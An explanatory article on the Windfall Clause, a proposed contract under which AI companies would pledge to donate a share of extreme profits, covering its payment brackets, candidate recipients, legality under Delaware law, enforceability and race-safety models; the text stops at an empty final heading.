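# The Windfall Clause: a proposed pledge by AI companies to share extreme profits, and its critics

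## What the pledge promises, how much it would cost and who would receive it

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company would promise to give away part of its profits if they became extremely large. The company would sign while such profits were still a remote prospect, and would owe little or nothing unless it earned them. Six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the fullest version in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposes a formula for the payments, argues that American company law permits the promise, and sketches three bodies that might receive the money.

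The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already used the phrase "windfall clause" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to illustrate his "common good principle", that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. In his blunter version, shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would be divided equally among all people. Bostrom thought a company could adopt this at almost no cost, since hardly any company expects to earn so much. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe, the report's lead author, recalled that people at the Oxford institute had liked the idea for some time but had not pursued it because they did not know whether company directors could lawfully agree to it. He took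 up that question as an intern in the summer of 2018, and the report grew from there.

The report's funders included the Open Philanthropy Project, the European Research Council, the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and OpenAI, an obvious candidate to sign the pledge. O'Keefe and his co-authors disclose that he was working at OpenAI by the time the report came out. They wrote that they were "not very confident" that companies ought to adopt the pledge, all things considered, but thought it promising enough to study further.

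O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind a future in which AI systems do most of the work that people now do for pay, and the income goes to the shareholders of one company or a handful. If machines could replace workers outright, wages would fall and the lost income would go to the machines' owners. Retraining would not help people whom a machine could outperform at any task. There might be few owners, because software costs almost nothing to copy. A system that learns from data in one field may also do better in the next, which gives large companies a reason to expand into every field. Poorer countries could lose their main advantage, cheap labour.

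"The Windfall Clause" acknowledges that economists disagree about most of this. For instance, AI might produce many separate monopolies rather than a single giant if skills learned in one field did not carry over to others. The paper calls a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and presents the clause as insurance against that outcome. It also suggests that the pledge might help even if the money never came, because people might fear AI less and the public could tell companies that bind themselves from companies that only publish ethical principles.

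### How much a signatory would owe

The 2020 report defines windfall profits as annual pre-tax profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. An earlier conference paper with the same title, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), defined them as profits that a company could not earn without a breakthrough in AI that transforms the economy. An oil company could in principle meet the first definition but not the second, by reaching 1% of GWP without AI. The payment formula avoids this difficulty by counting all of a signatory's profits, whatever their source.

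That formula, the windfall function, works like an income tax with brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its bracket. The last two columns below follow from the rates.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Total owed at the top of the bracket, as a share of GWP | Total owed there, as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% | 0.9% |
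| 1% to 10% | 20% | 1.809% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.809% | 46.8% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of GWP would owe nothing on the first 0.1% of GWP, 1% on the next 0.9%, and 20% on the remaining 1%. The total is 0.009% plus 0.2%, or 0.209% of GWP, which is about a tenth of its profits.

The other example, in dollars, is a hypothetical company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, close to the median date by which AI researchers in one survey expected machines to outperform people at every task. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecast a GWP of $268 trillion for that year, in 2010 dollars. The company would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion. The total, $488.12 billion a year, exceeds what Americans gave to charity in 2018.

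O'Keefe and colleagues offered the brackets as a proof of concept and judged them against six requirements. Anyone should be able to work out what a company owes (transparency). The amount should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough to matter against the harms that prompted the pledge (adequacy). A company should pay small sums well before any windfall (pre-windfall commitment). These early payments would let the recipients build their organisation while little is at stake, and the company could not easily argue later that it never meant the promise. A company that earns more should always keep more after paying what it owes (incentive alignment). Signing should not let rivals that have not signed overtake the company (competitiveness).

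The brackets do reasonably well on most of these. The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company already gives away. Although the rate then jumps to 20%, the higher rate applies only to profit above the threshold. A company that crosses it by one dollar owes twenty cents on that dollar, so it has no lump sum to avoid by keeping its profit below the threshold.

However, scale-sensitivity and adequacy can conflict sharply, as the 2060 example shows. The OECD forecast did not account for advanced AI. If AI doubled world output to $536 trillion while the company still earned $5 trillion, the company's profits would drop to 0.93% of GWP, just under the 1% line, and its payment would fall from $488 billion to about $45 billion. The world would be much richer, which is the argument for measuring profits against GWP. But displaced workers would not necessarily be richer, and the fund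 meant to help them would receive far less money.

The higher rates could also discourage investment, according to a commenter on the effective altruism forum where O'Keefe posted a summary, *FHI Report*. In the commenter's example, an investment that returns 20% before tax is attractive, but a corporate tax of about 25% and a clause payment of 50% would leave a return of 5%. That is probably too little to justify the risk, and society would lose whatever the abandoned projects would have produced. O'Keefe agreed that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent but said the benefits probably outweigh the loss. The 50% rate starts only when one company's profits reach a tenth of world output. At the 20% rate, the same investment would return 11%, compared with 15% without the clause. This reduction would matter most when a company was deciding whether to expand further.

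### Where large companies stand now

The Windfall Clause report uses figures for 2018, when gross world product was about $85.8 trillion and payments would have started at $85.8 billion of profit. Only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned more than that. With profits of about $111 billion, it would have owed roughly $250 million. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. Both profit figures appear to be after tax, but the clause counts profit before tax, so the relevant profits were probably somewhat higher than the report's figures.

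Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since become profitable enough that it would owe money under the clause. Its net income for 2025 was $132.2 billion, according to Verdict, a business news site. The clause counts profit before tax, which was higher still. Alphabet would owe nothing only if gross world product had grown by more than half since 2018, to over $132 trillion.

The payment would be small at current profits. If GWP is $115 trillion, roughly its level in the mid-2020s, payments start once a company's annual profit passes $115 billion. Based on its 2025 net income, Alphabet would owe $172 million. If it paid tax at the US federal rate of 21%, its pre-tax profit was about $167 billion, and a pledge based on that figure would require about $520 million, or 0.3% of the profit. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft would likewise owe nothing on their first $115 billion of pre-tax profit and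 1% of anything above it. Even a company earning $200 billion would owe only $850 million. The 20% rate would begin at $1.15 trillion a year, seven to nine times what Alphabet earned in 2025.

If Alphabet had signed in 2020, it would now be making the small practice payments that O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to see before any windfall. It would also face the question of how to measure profit, which they left for later. They define it as income before income taxes, which includes gains and losses on investments. Alphabet's operating income for 2025 was $129.0 billion, less than its net income, so income from outside its operations more than covered its entire tax bill. In the third quarter of 2026, operating income rose by 30% to $40.58 billion while net income fell by 24% to $26.47 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The main cause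 was an $8.66 billion loss on shares Alphabet holds, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. That $19.4 billion swing changes a payment by $194 million at the 1% rate and by $3.9 billion at the 20% rate, even though the company's business has not got any worse.

### Other ways to set the payment

O'Keefe and colleagues thought a formula based on market value, the total price of a company's shares, was "especially promising". Managers can find ways to shrink reported profits, but they cannot easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. Under such a formula, however, a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit, and investors often value AI companies highly long before they earn anything.

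A company could also pay in shares. It would give a charity bonds that convert into shares only once profits or market value pass a set level. The charity would then own part of the company and collect part of its later profits, at the expense of the other shareholders. This arrangement was meant to help signatories raise capital, because they could sell new investors a class of shares with a better claim to the windfall than the charity's.

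A commenter on O'Keefe's forum summary, who had spent five years as an equity analyst, doubted that paying in shares instead of cash would change much. A company can issue $1 billion of shares to raise cash it owes, or spend $1 billion buying back shares to offset those it hands over, so the effect on investors is the same. Exempting all shares issued after the signing would protect new investors but greatly weaken the pledge. A start-up that signed on its first day would issue so many new shares over the years that the clause might cover only 1% of the company by the time it went public. O'Keefe replied that the later advice was to issue a special class of shares at signing, ranking behind all others and worth very little at first, and to keep them in trust. This addresses the complaint about dilution only if the terms of those shares stop later share issues from shrinking their claim, which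 the exchange did not settle.

Another variant caps what investors can receive, as OpenAI did when it limited its first investors to a hundred times what they had invested. Each share would pay dividends up to a fixed total, and any further money would go to the charity. A cap would directly limit how much a few very lucky shareholders gain, while a payment by the company does so only indirectly. It would also mean that shareholders who had reached the cap could never receive another dividend.

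O'Keefe and colleagues also suggested asking less of companies that are more likely to earn a windfall, since the same promise costs them more in expectation. This makes sense as a way to get signatures, but the companies most likely to have to keep their promises would then make the smallest ones.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues would not object to a government taxing a windfall, but they point out that tax revenue mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, whereas a private recipient could spend the money anywhere. They call this recipient the distributor. It would collect the payments, pass them on and be the other party to the contract. They want it to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies that pay, and they sketch three candidates without choosing among them.

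The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a panel of experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would give grants to whatever projects do the most good per dollar. It is the strongest of the three on effectiveness. To keep managers accountable, several would have to approve each grant, they would live in different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefits their own. The fund's charter would also give an outside party the right to sue managers who misuse its funds, an idea borrowed from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for this, and attorneys general have little reason to do so. The fund's weak point is legitimacy, because nobody elects the experts and the best opportunities lie mostly in the poorest countries, so people elsewhere might receive nothing. One suggested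 remedy is to guarantee every country a fixed sum, perhaps in proportion to its population. This would win consent but give up some of the effectiveness that justified a panel of experts.

Under the Windfall Trust, every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary. People might accept this as fair, and beneficiaries could hold the trustees to account under ordinary trust law. O'Keefe and colleagues postpone the question of whether anyone could administer a trust for the whole of humanity. Shared among ten billion people, the $488 billion of the 2060 example comes to only about $49 each a year, and people who had lost their jobs would get no more than anyone else. In discussing a universal basic income, which the trust resembles, O'Keefe and colleagues cite the charity evaluator GiveWell, which found that deworming and malaria prevention do more good per dollar than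 cash. They add that cash payments do little for public goods. The trust might also use its money to buy the successful company or its assets, which would return part of the windfall to the investors who had given it up.

The AI for Good Fund would pay for projects that use AI to advance the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. An oversight body would create, fund and close specialised teams in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Governments have already agreed on the goals, which gives the fund some legitimacy, and its board would include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives. However, the focus on AI narrows the choice of projects, and mosquito nets may save more lives than a machine-learning project that costs the same. One team could go beyond AI projects by paying people who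 had lost their jobs to study or to work in their communities. Accountability is harder here than in the other two designs, because AI companies would help to oversee money that the teams may spend on AI. Under the proposal, the paying company could even supply AI services instead of part of the cash, if a team had asked for them.

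## Whether a company may sign, and whether it would

Shareholders might well sue directors who promised away a fifth or a half of a company's future profits, because directors manage other people's money. O'Keefe and colleagues examine this risk mainly under the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

### Corporate gifts under Delaware law

Delaware's corporation statute gives every company the power to donate to charity, but directors have a fiduciary duty to use that power in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. When shareholders challenge a gift, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had nothing personal to gain. Goodwill is enough of a benefit to the company, and the benefit can be uncertain or hard to measure.

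Delaware courts also require gifts to be "reasonable". Judges look to federal tax law for guidance on size. A company can deduct donations only up to 10% of its taxable income, so a gift within that limit will usually look reasonable.

The main precedent is *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990). Occidental Petroleum had agreed to build a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer, and name it after him. The building, which included a garage for the company's use, would cost about $50 million, and an annuity to run the museum another $35.6 million. Together they came to about 15% of Occidental's pre-tax earnings for 1988. Several shareholders sued, and some of them agreed to a settlement that capped the spending and put Occidental's name on the building. Delaware's Court of Chancery called the settlement "meager" but approved it, and found the gift "within the range of reasonableness".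 The state's Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (Holland, 1991).

O'Keefe and colleagues read the case as upholding the gift, but it is a weaker precedent than that suggests, because neither court held a trial on whether the gift was lawful. The Court of Chancery asked whether the shareholders were giving up a good claim for too little, and concluded that they would probably have lost anyway. The Supreme Court asked only whether the lower court had abused its discretion. The case still offers some support for corporate donations, because a museum for the chief executive's own paintings is an especially hard gift to defend. O'Keefe and colleagues also found no modern American decision that struck down a corporate donation.

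Eight outside directors of Occidental considered the plan with a 96-page legal memorandum and a tax opinion, and later hired their own lawyers. A board that signed a Windfall Clause would need a similar record of careful preparation. It should also exclude from the vote anyone the distributor employs, since Delaware courts have doubted the independence of directors who work for a nonprofit when its donors are involved.

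### The cost on the day of signing

Under the illustrative brackets, a company's payment would exceed the limit of 10% of profits once those profits passed about 1.9% of GWP. The $488.12 billion payment in the 2060 example is just under the limit, at 9.8% of profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, not by the eventual payment. Courts already treat business decisions this way, because directors who feared being judged in hindsight would avoid risky investments that were good for shareholders on average.

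The clause's proponents compare it to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been worth about $100 million. The options let him buy shares at six cents each. In 2012 and 2013 he used them to buy 120 million shares, for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. Options are valued as of when they are granted, not by the eventual gain, which would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company. The analogy supports valuing a Windfall Clause as of when it is signed, but little else. Facebook gave the options to someone whose work could raise the share price, whereas a Windfall Clause pays an outsider, so directors must find the company's benefit elsewhere.

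To estimate the expected cost of signing, O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company that signs in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060 on, and otherwise owes nothing. They discount future payments at 10% a year, roughly what internet software companies pay for capital. The result is $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year.

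The calculation contains an error. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1. Over 41 years, the usual method gives about $1.08 billion from the same inputs, a recalculated figure that does not appear in the 2020 report. This is 2.6 times Gilead's donations, but a company with $10.8 billion of taxable income could give that much in a single year without exceeding the 10% limit. The legal argument therefore still holds for a large, profitable company. A start-up with no taxable income is harder to judge because its limit would be zero, and a court would presumably have to compare the cost with the company's value.

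The assumed probability matters much more than the discounting. If a company had a 10% chance of owing the same annual sum starting ten years after it signed, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. Its directors could hardly defend that as an ordinary gift. The argument is strongest for companies that sign early or have little chance of a windfall, and it weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this and call the project time-sensitive.

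### Changes in the law since 2020

Delaware amended its corporation statute in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21. According to the law firm Morris James (2025), the changes protect deals in which directors, officers or a controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest, provided the company follows set procedures. This would matter if, for example, a founder also ran the charity that was to receive the windfall. The bill also narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records (Taft, *Delaware Revamps Corporate Law With Senate Bill 21*), which makes it harder to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Both changes help directors a little, but neither alters the power to donate or the test of reasonableness.

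Congress has made small corporate gifts more expensive. Since the start of 2026, companies can deduct only the part of their donations that exceeds 1% of taxable income, and the 10% ceiling remains, as National Law Review's *Congress Imposes 1% Floor on Corporate Charitable Deductions* (2025) explains. Without planning, a company could permanently lose the deduction for the part below the floor, according to KPMG's *Navigating the new 1% floor on corporate charitable deductions* (2025). Until its profits pass 1% of GWP, a signatory never owes more than 0.9% of its profits, so the small practice payments alone would usually earn no deduction. In the 2060 example, the company would owe $488 billion under the clause, and the floor would add about $10.5 billion in tax at the current 21% rate. The legal argument is largely unaffected, because a court looking for an upper limit would still find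 10%.

A company can also avoid much of the difficulty by becoming a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware has offered since 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. If the charter names sharing the gains from AI as that benefit, directors can justify the clause by more than its value to shareholders. They would still have to balance all three, and the form does not require them to give away anything in particular.

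In China, the company law in force in 2020 required companies to "bear social responsibilities", and the government encouraged corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively conclude that the clause would face less resistance there, but none of them is an expert in Chinese law.

### What a company might gain

A company that is allowed to sign still needs a reason to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing could bring goodwill among customers, easier recruitment and less political risk. On recruitment, they cite employee protests at Google and Microsoft over military and immigration contracts, and a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. But the wage study compares companies' general reputations. A researcher might accept less pay to work somewhere with a visible social mission but care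 little about a promise that will probably never cost the company anything.

The political argument is more persuasive. A company earning trillions of dollars while many people lose their jobs could expect heavy taxes or even nationalisation. If it had already promised to share the money worldwide, governments might be less inclined to do either, and other countries would have a reason to object if the host country seized the company. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, is a loose precedent. It made so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor refused because accepting would have drawn attention to how much the company was earning.

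A government could also tax the windfall, and the company would then pay twice. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting a suitable tax replace the payments, with an independent body deciding which taxes qualify. That would protect the company but also give it a reason to lobby for a tax that cost less than the clause.

The benefits would start at signing and the costs might come decades later, which makes the bargain more attractive. A commenter on *FHI Report* who had asked some accountants said that international accounting rules would probably not require a company to disclose so remote an obligation. O'Keefe thought this would be very helpful if true. But so remote a promise may also fail to impress employees or governments. A signature is also some evidence that the company does not expect to pay, because, as O'Keefe and colleagues themselves point out, directors who respect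 their fiduciary duty should be less willing to sign the more likely they think a windfall is.

### Lost investment and rivals that do not sign

Larks, the former equity analyst who doubted that paying in shares would help, also thought the 2020 report had missed the main economic objection to taxing profits. The report discusses whether the burden falls on rich shareholders or on everyone else. Larks pointed instead to the Chamley–Judd result, an economic theorem that says taxing the returns to capital is a bad idea in the long run because it discourages investment and leaves everyone poorer, including workers. Larks illustrated this loss with the investment whose return falls from 20% to 5%.

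Making the pledge voluntary does not help much either. A company might sign while the promise costs it little and later find its incentives badly distorted. It might then sell a risky but innovative division that it would otherwise have kept. A chief executive might sign for good publicity, or because a public campaign made refusal embarrassing.

In the discussion of *FHI Report*, O'Keefe conceded that the report had not dealt adequately with the economic literature, and that the clause is not the best way to make companies pay for the particular harms they cause. But he defended it as a reasonable approximation, like a fuel tax that pays for roads. Fuel use roughly tracks wear on the road, and he expected windfall profits to roughly track harm from AI, but the comparison works only if the most profitable AI companies are also the most dangerous.

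A more immediate worry is that investors would favor rivals that had not signed. In the 2060 example, the clause takes 9.8% of profits. If half of a company's value came from the chance of such a windfall, its shares would be worth roughly 5% less than those of an identical company without the clause. That handicap is modest, but it penalizes the company for being willing to share. O'Keefe and colleagues write that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives.

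O'Keefe later suggested giving the charity very junior shares at signing, which would make the cost visible to new investors. They could then pay less for their shares, leaving the existing owners to bear the loss. The loss would remain because, as Larks argued, a company is worth what its future payments to investors are worth, and no arrangement of shares changes that total if a fixed part of the profits goes elsewhere.

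### How sharing the prize could make a race safer

If every competitor signed, investors could not move to a rival outside the clause. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, study that case and argue that companies would have a much stronger reason to join than goodwill. They start from a model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so the firm with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

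In the model, how hard the firms race depends on their enmity, meaning how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0.8, a firm considers a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster, so a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser.

Suppose the leading firm is ahead of its one rival by 0.3 in capability, and both know it. The leader wants to be safe, but if it is too careful, the rival can overtake it by taking more risk. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake it is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.375. The rival could then win only by cutting its own safety to 0.075, for an expected payoff of 0.075. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.2 times 0.375, which is also 0.075, so it gains nothing by overtaking. The risk of disaster is then 62.5%.

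Suppose that both firms have pledged half the prize to good causes. The model now includes a donation enmity, which measures how bad a firm considers it for the money to go to those causes. If this is 0.2, the firms value donated money at 80% of what they would value it as profit. Winning safely is then worth 0.9 and losing 0.5. Because losing is worth more than half as much as winning, instead of a fifth, the firms have much less reason to gamble, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.675. The winner is better off even after giving up half its profits, because it is much more likely to survive.

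If the donation enmity is 1, the firms regard the donations as worthless. The pledge then halves both the winner's and the loser's payoffs, so the ratio between them stays the same, and safety does not change. The table applies the equations of Bova and colleagues to these cases and two others.

| Share of prize pledged | Donation enmity | Safety | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
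|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 9.8%, as in the 2060 example | 0.2 | 0.407 | 0.399 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.338 |
| 68% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.605 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0.038 |

In this case, a pledge of about two thirds of the prize eliminates the risk of disaster. Under the brackets that O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed, a company in their 2060 example would give up 9.8% of its profits, and safety would rise only from 0.375 to 0.407.

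Bova and colleagues find that firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions. In their main example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 sign before they know who will lead, and both can expect to gain from pledging the whole prize if the donation enmity is at most about 0.4. This limit rises with more competitors, higher enmity or closer capabilities, so a pledge becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. Firms that learn who is ahead usually still prefer the pledge to none, although the leader may want a weaker one. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it can be fully safe without a pledge, because such a leader can only lose by signing.

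These results rest on strong assumptions. In the model, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single refusal defeats it, and O'Keefe warned that an agreement among rivals might conflict with competition law. The model also assumes that more safety always means slower development, that every firm suffers equally in a disaster, and that the winner pays what it promised. It assigns all firms the same donation enmity, as if the winner and the losers would be equally happy with how the money was spent.

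### Who would control the money

In 2023 Larks disputed that last assumption, arguing that the clause could make a race worse. A chief executive normally has little freedom to spend a company's profits, because the board watches large decisions and the money belongs to shareholders. Under a Windfall Clause, perhaps half the profits would go to charitable purposes, and in practice the chief executive might choose them. The chief executive could not spend the money on personal luxuries but could spend it on political causes, which may matter more to someone who is already rich. The chief executives who lost the race probably own shares in the winner through index funds, and the clause would reduce what they gain from those shares.

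In the model, this could lower the leader's safety. If half the prize is pledged in the same race, and the winner values the donations as highly as profit while the loser considers them worthless, winning safely is worth 1 and losing only 0.1, compared with 0.2 when there is no pledge. The leader's safety then falls from 0.375 to 0.333. Bova and colleagues do not consider this case, but it follows from their reasoning if the two firms can have different donation enmities.

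The obvious reply is that all three distribution sketches in the 2020 report give the money to an outside body. Larks answered that no company had yet set up such a binding trust, and that managers would greatly influence its design if one did. Letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings would take power from the chief executive. But shareholders who already give to charity could reduce their other gifts, so the clause would change nothing for them.

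Larks's preferred remedy was for companies to choose the recipients in advance, with every company choosing the same ones if possible, though none of the available candidates seemed ideal. If both firms in the example accepted a recipient with a donation enmity of 0.2, safety would return to 0.675. They would have to agree on the recipient before either firm knew it would win.

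## Whether the promise would hold when payment falls due

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars might regret its promise, and its shareholders almost certainly would. The directors who signed could have left by then, so the distributor would need a contract that courts would enforce against people who had never wanted it.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would treat the promise as binding. A contract normally requires each side to give the other something, which lawyers call consideration. The distributor could agree to publicise the company's giving or set up charitable programmes. The exchange need not be equal. Even one dollar would be enough, according to John Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, the first of a law student's series of forum posts on the clause outside the United States.

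If the distributor gave nothing in return for the pledge, it could still invoke promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise because someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats charitable pledges as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them. In one of its illustrations, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two. The estate owes the rest because the university carried on with its fundraising campaign. California and New York require proof of reliance. O'Keefe and colleagues think that setting up a distributor, or persuading other companies to sign, would be enough.

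Estoppel is the weaker basis, because the same rule allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires". A judge might order the company to repay only what the distributor had spent on preparations. Since a real exchange costs almost nothing, a careful drafter would not rely on estoppel.

### Shareholders who sue late

Shareholders might ignore the clause for decades and then ask a court to stop the first large payment. O'Keefe and colleagues expect the business judgment rule to defeat such a suit. If it did not, they write, the shareholders would have to show that money could not repair the harm to them and that stopping the payment would be fair to everyone it affected. Money can repair lost profits, but Delaware courts appear to make an exception to the first requirement when directors are about to breach their fiduciary duty, so the outcome would probably depend on fairness.

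Here the distributor's contract should protect it. In the El Paso litigation of 2012, shareholders challenged the energy company's merger with Kinder Morgan. Delaware's Court of Chancery thought they would probably win on the merits and suffer irreparable harm, but it refused the order they wanted because Kinder Morgan would have had to accept a bargain it had never made. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one exception, the *Revlon* case, in which the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual option to buy company assets. That bidder was not an innocent party, because it had helped Revlon shut out a rival offer. A distributor run by the founder who had pushed the clause through the board might look just as compromised.

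The shareholders would probably also be too late to sue. Delaware courts usually allow three years for a claim that directors breached their duty. In *Kahn v. Seaboard* (1993), shareholders sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract that had chartered seven of the company's ships for ten years, allegedly to benefit insiders. They argued that each payment was a fresh wrong. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company took on the obligation, and that the payments were "legal obligations, not wrongs". On this reasoning, shareholders would have three years from signing to challenge the clause, while it still appeared to cost almost nothing.

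Delaware courts have continued to apply this rule. In 2007 the Court of Chancery rejected a complaint about what Coca-Cola did in 2004 under a 1986 contract, as Morris James' *Court of Chancery Explains Limitations Period* reports. The federal district court in Delaware has since relied on *Kahn v. Seaboard* in an ordinary contract dispute. But in *Buerger v. Appel* (2012), the company could cancel its contract every year, and the court held that each decision not to cancel was a new one that shareholders could challenge, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains When Continuing Wrong Theory Applies*. An exit option might make a Windfall Clause easier to sign, but under that reasoning it would give shareholders a new chance to sue each time the option came up.

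Time limits could hurt the distributor too, since a company might conceal a breach for more than three years. Delaware law (*Del. Code 10, § 8106*) lets the parties to a written contract involving at least $100,000 set a longer period, up to 20 years from when the claim arises, and a Windfall Clause should specify the full 20 years.

### Moving the profits out of reach

A signatory could try to avoid the debt instead of disputing it, most simply by booking the profits in an affiliated company that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries together, wherever earned. Keeping profits abroad, which has long cut multinationals' American tax bills, would not help, because the clause could count foreign profits as soon as a subsidiary earned them.

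The company might instead pay the money out as dividends before the distributor could collect. American companies may pay dividends only out of surplus, after allowing for what they owe, so this would be illegal if the clause were binding. The dividends would not reduce the debt either, because companies calculate profit before they pay dividends. A commenter on Bridge's introduction suggested that the company could more subtly buy assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge replied that shareholders were unlikely to own anything worth 0.1% of world output, so a purchase large enough to matter would be a clear case of bad faith.

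Selling the technology to a company that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm, XYZ Corp., in which two thirds of the value of its AI would go to the clause and one third to shareholders. If the AI is worth $3 trillion, shareholders expect $1 trillion. The clause would also take two thirds of the sale price, because that counts as profit. A price of $2.4 trillion would therefore leave shareholders with $0.8 trillion, and directors who accepted any offer below $3 trillion would be failing in their duty.

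This assumes that the clause takes the same share of the sale price as it would of later profits, but under the 2020 brackets it does not. Suppose that world output stays at $115 trillion and a company's only asset is a technology with a one-in-ten chance of earning $2 trillion a year for five years. The expected profit, ignoring discounting, is $1 trillion. If the company keeps the technology and succeeds, it will owe about $180 billion a year, so its shareholders can expect $910 billion. If it sells the technology for $1 trillion, it will owe only about $9 billion, because the price is too low to reach the 20% rate. Selling would leave shareholders better off at any price above about $918 billion, so the directors' duty to them would be a reason to sell.

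A sale could even leave the windfall with the original shareholders. In another example from the discussion of Bridge's introduction, a shareholder believes that one business unit has a 30% chance of triggering the clause soon, but few other people know this. The shareholder gets the company to sell the unit to a second company for shares, which the first company hands to its own shareholders as a dividend. They still own the technology, but the clause no longer applies to it. The distributor could accuse the company of bad faith, but it would have to persuade a judge that a single unit might soon earn more than 1% of world output.

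### A company richer than its opponents

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a signatory that owed a windfall would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world". It might outmatch the distributor in court, find an unforeseen loophole, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a long reach and a good record of enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that could help the company in litigation. These measures would help in a fair trial, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no contract can guarantee one.

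In 2020 the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued that a company making $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape that year's payment. The people drafting the clause would have to anticipate the company's arguments with perhaps a millionth of that, $10 million, which he already considered an extravagant budget.

Leike found no lawsuit in which one side outspent the other by close to a million to one. In the American tobacco settlement, cigarette companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, and the states that had sued them paid more than $8 billion in legal fees. To reach that ratio, the companies would have had to spend only about $8,000 on their defense. The "McLibel" case was much more lopsided, but its ratio was still below a thousand to one. McDonald's sued two campaigners in 1990 over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests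 and mistreating animals. It reportedly spent several million dollars, while they spent about £30,000 over ten years. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair.

Leike's $10 trillion is too high for the clause O'Keefe and colleagues proposed. If world output were $110 trillion, a company earning $11 trillion would owe 1% of $990 billion plus 20% of $9.9 trillion, or about $2 trillion. It would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid one year's payment, so the ratio falls to 200,000 to one. That is still at least 200 times as lopsided as McLibel. If one ruling could cancel five years of payments, the stakes would again be $10 trillion.

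A better reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will do little to change a judge's mind. The distributor could also spend more than the original drafting budget, either by using the company's money if the contract covered its fees or by selling part of its claim to investors who would fund the lawsuit. But diminishing returns matter less if the contract contains a real loophole, which a company might find for a few million dollars, or if the company spends its money on changing the law.

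### The remedies problem

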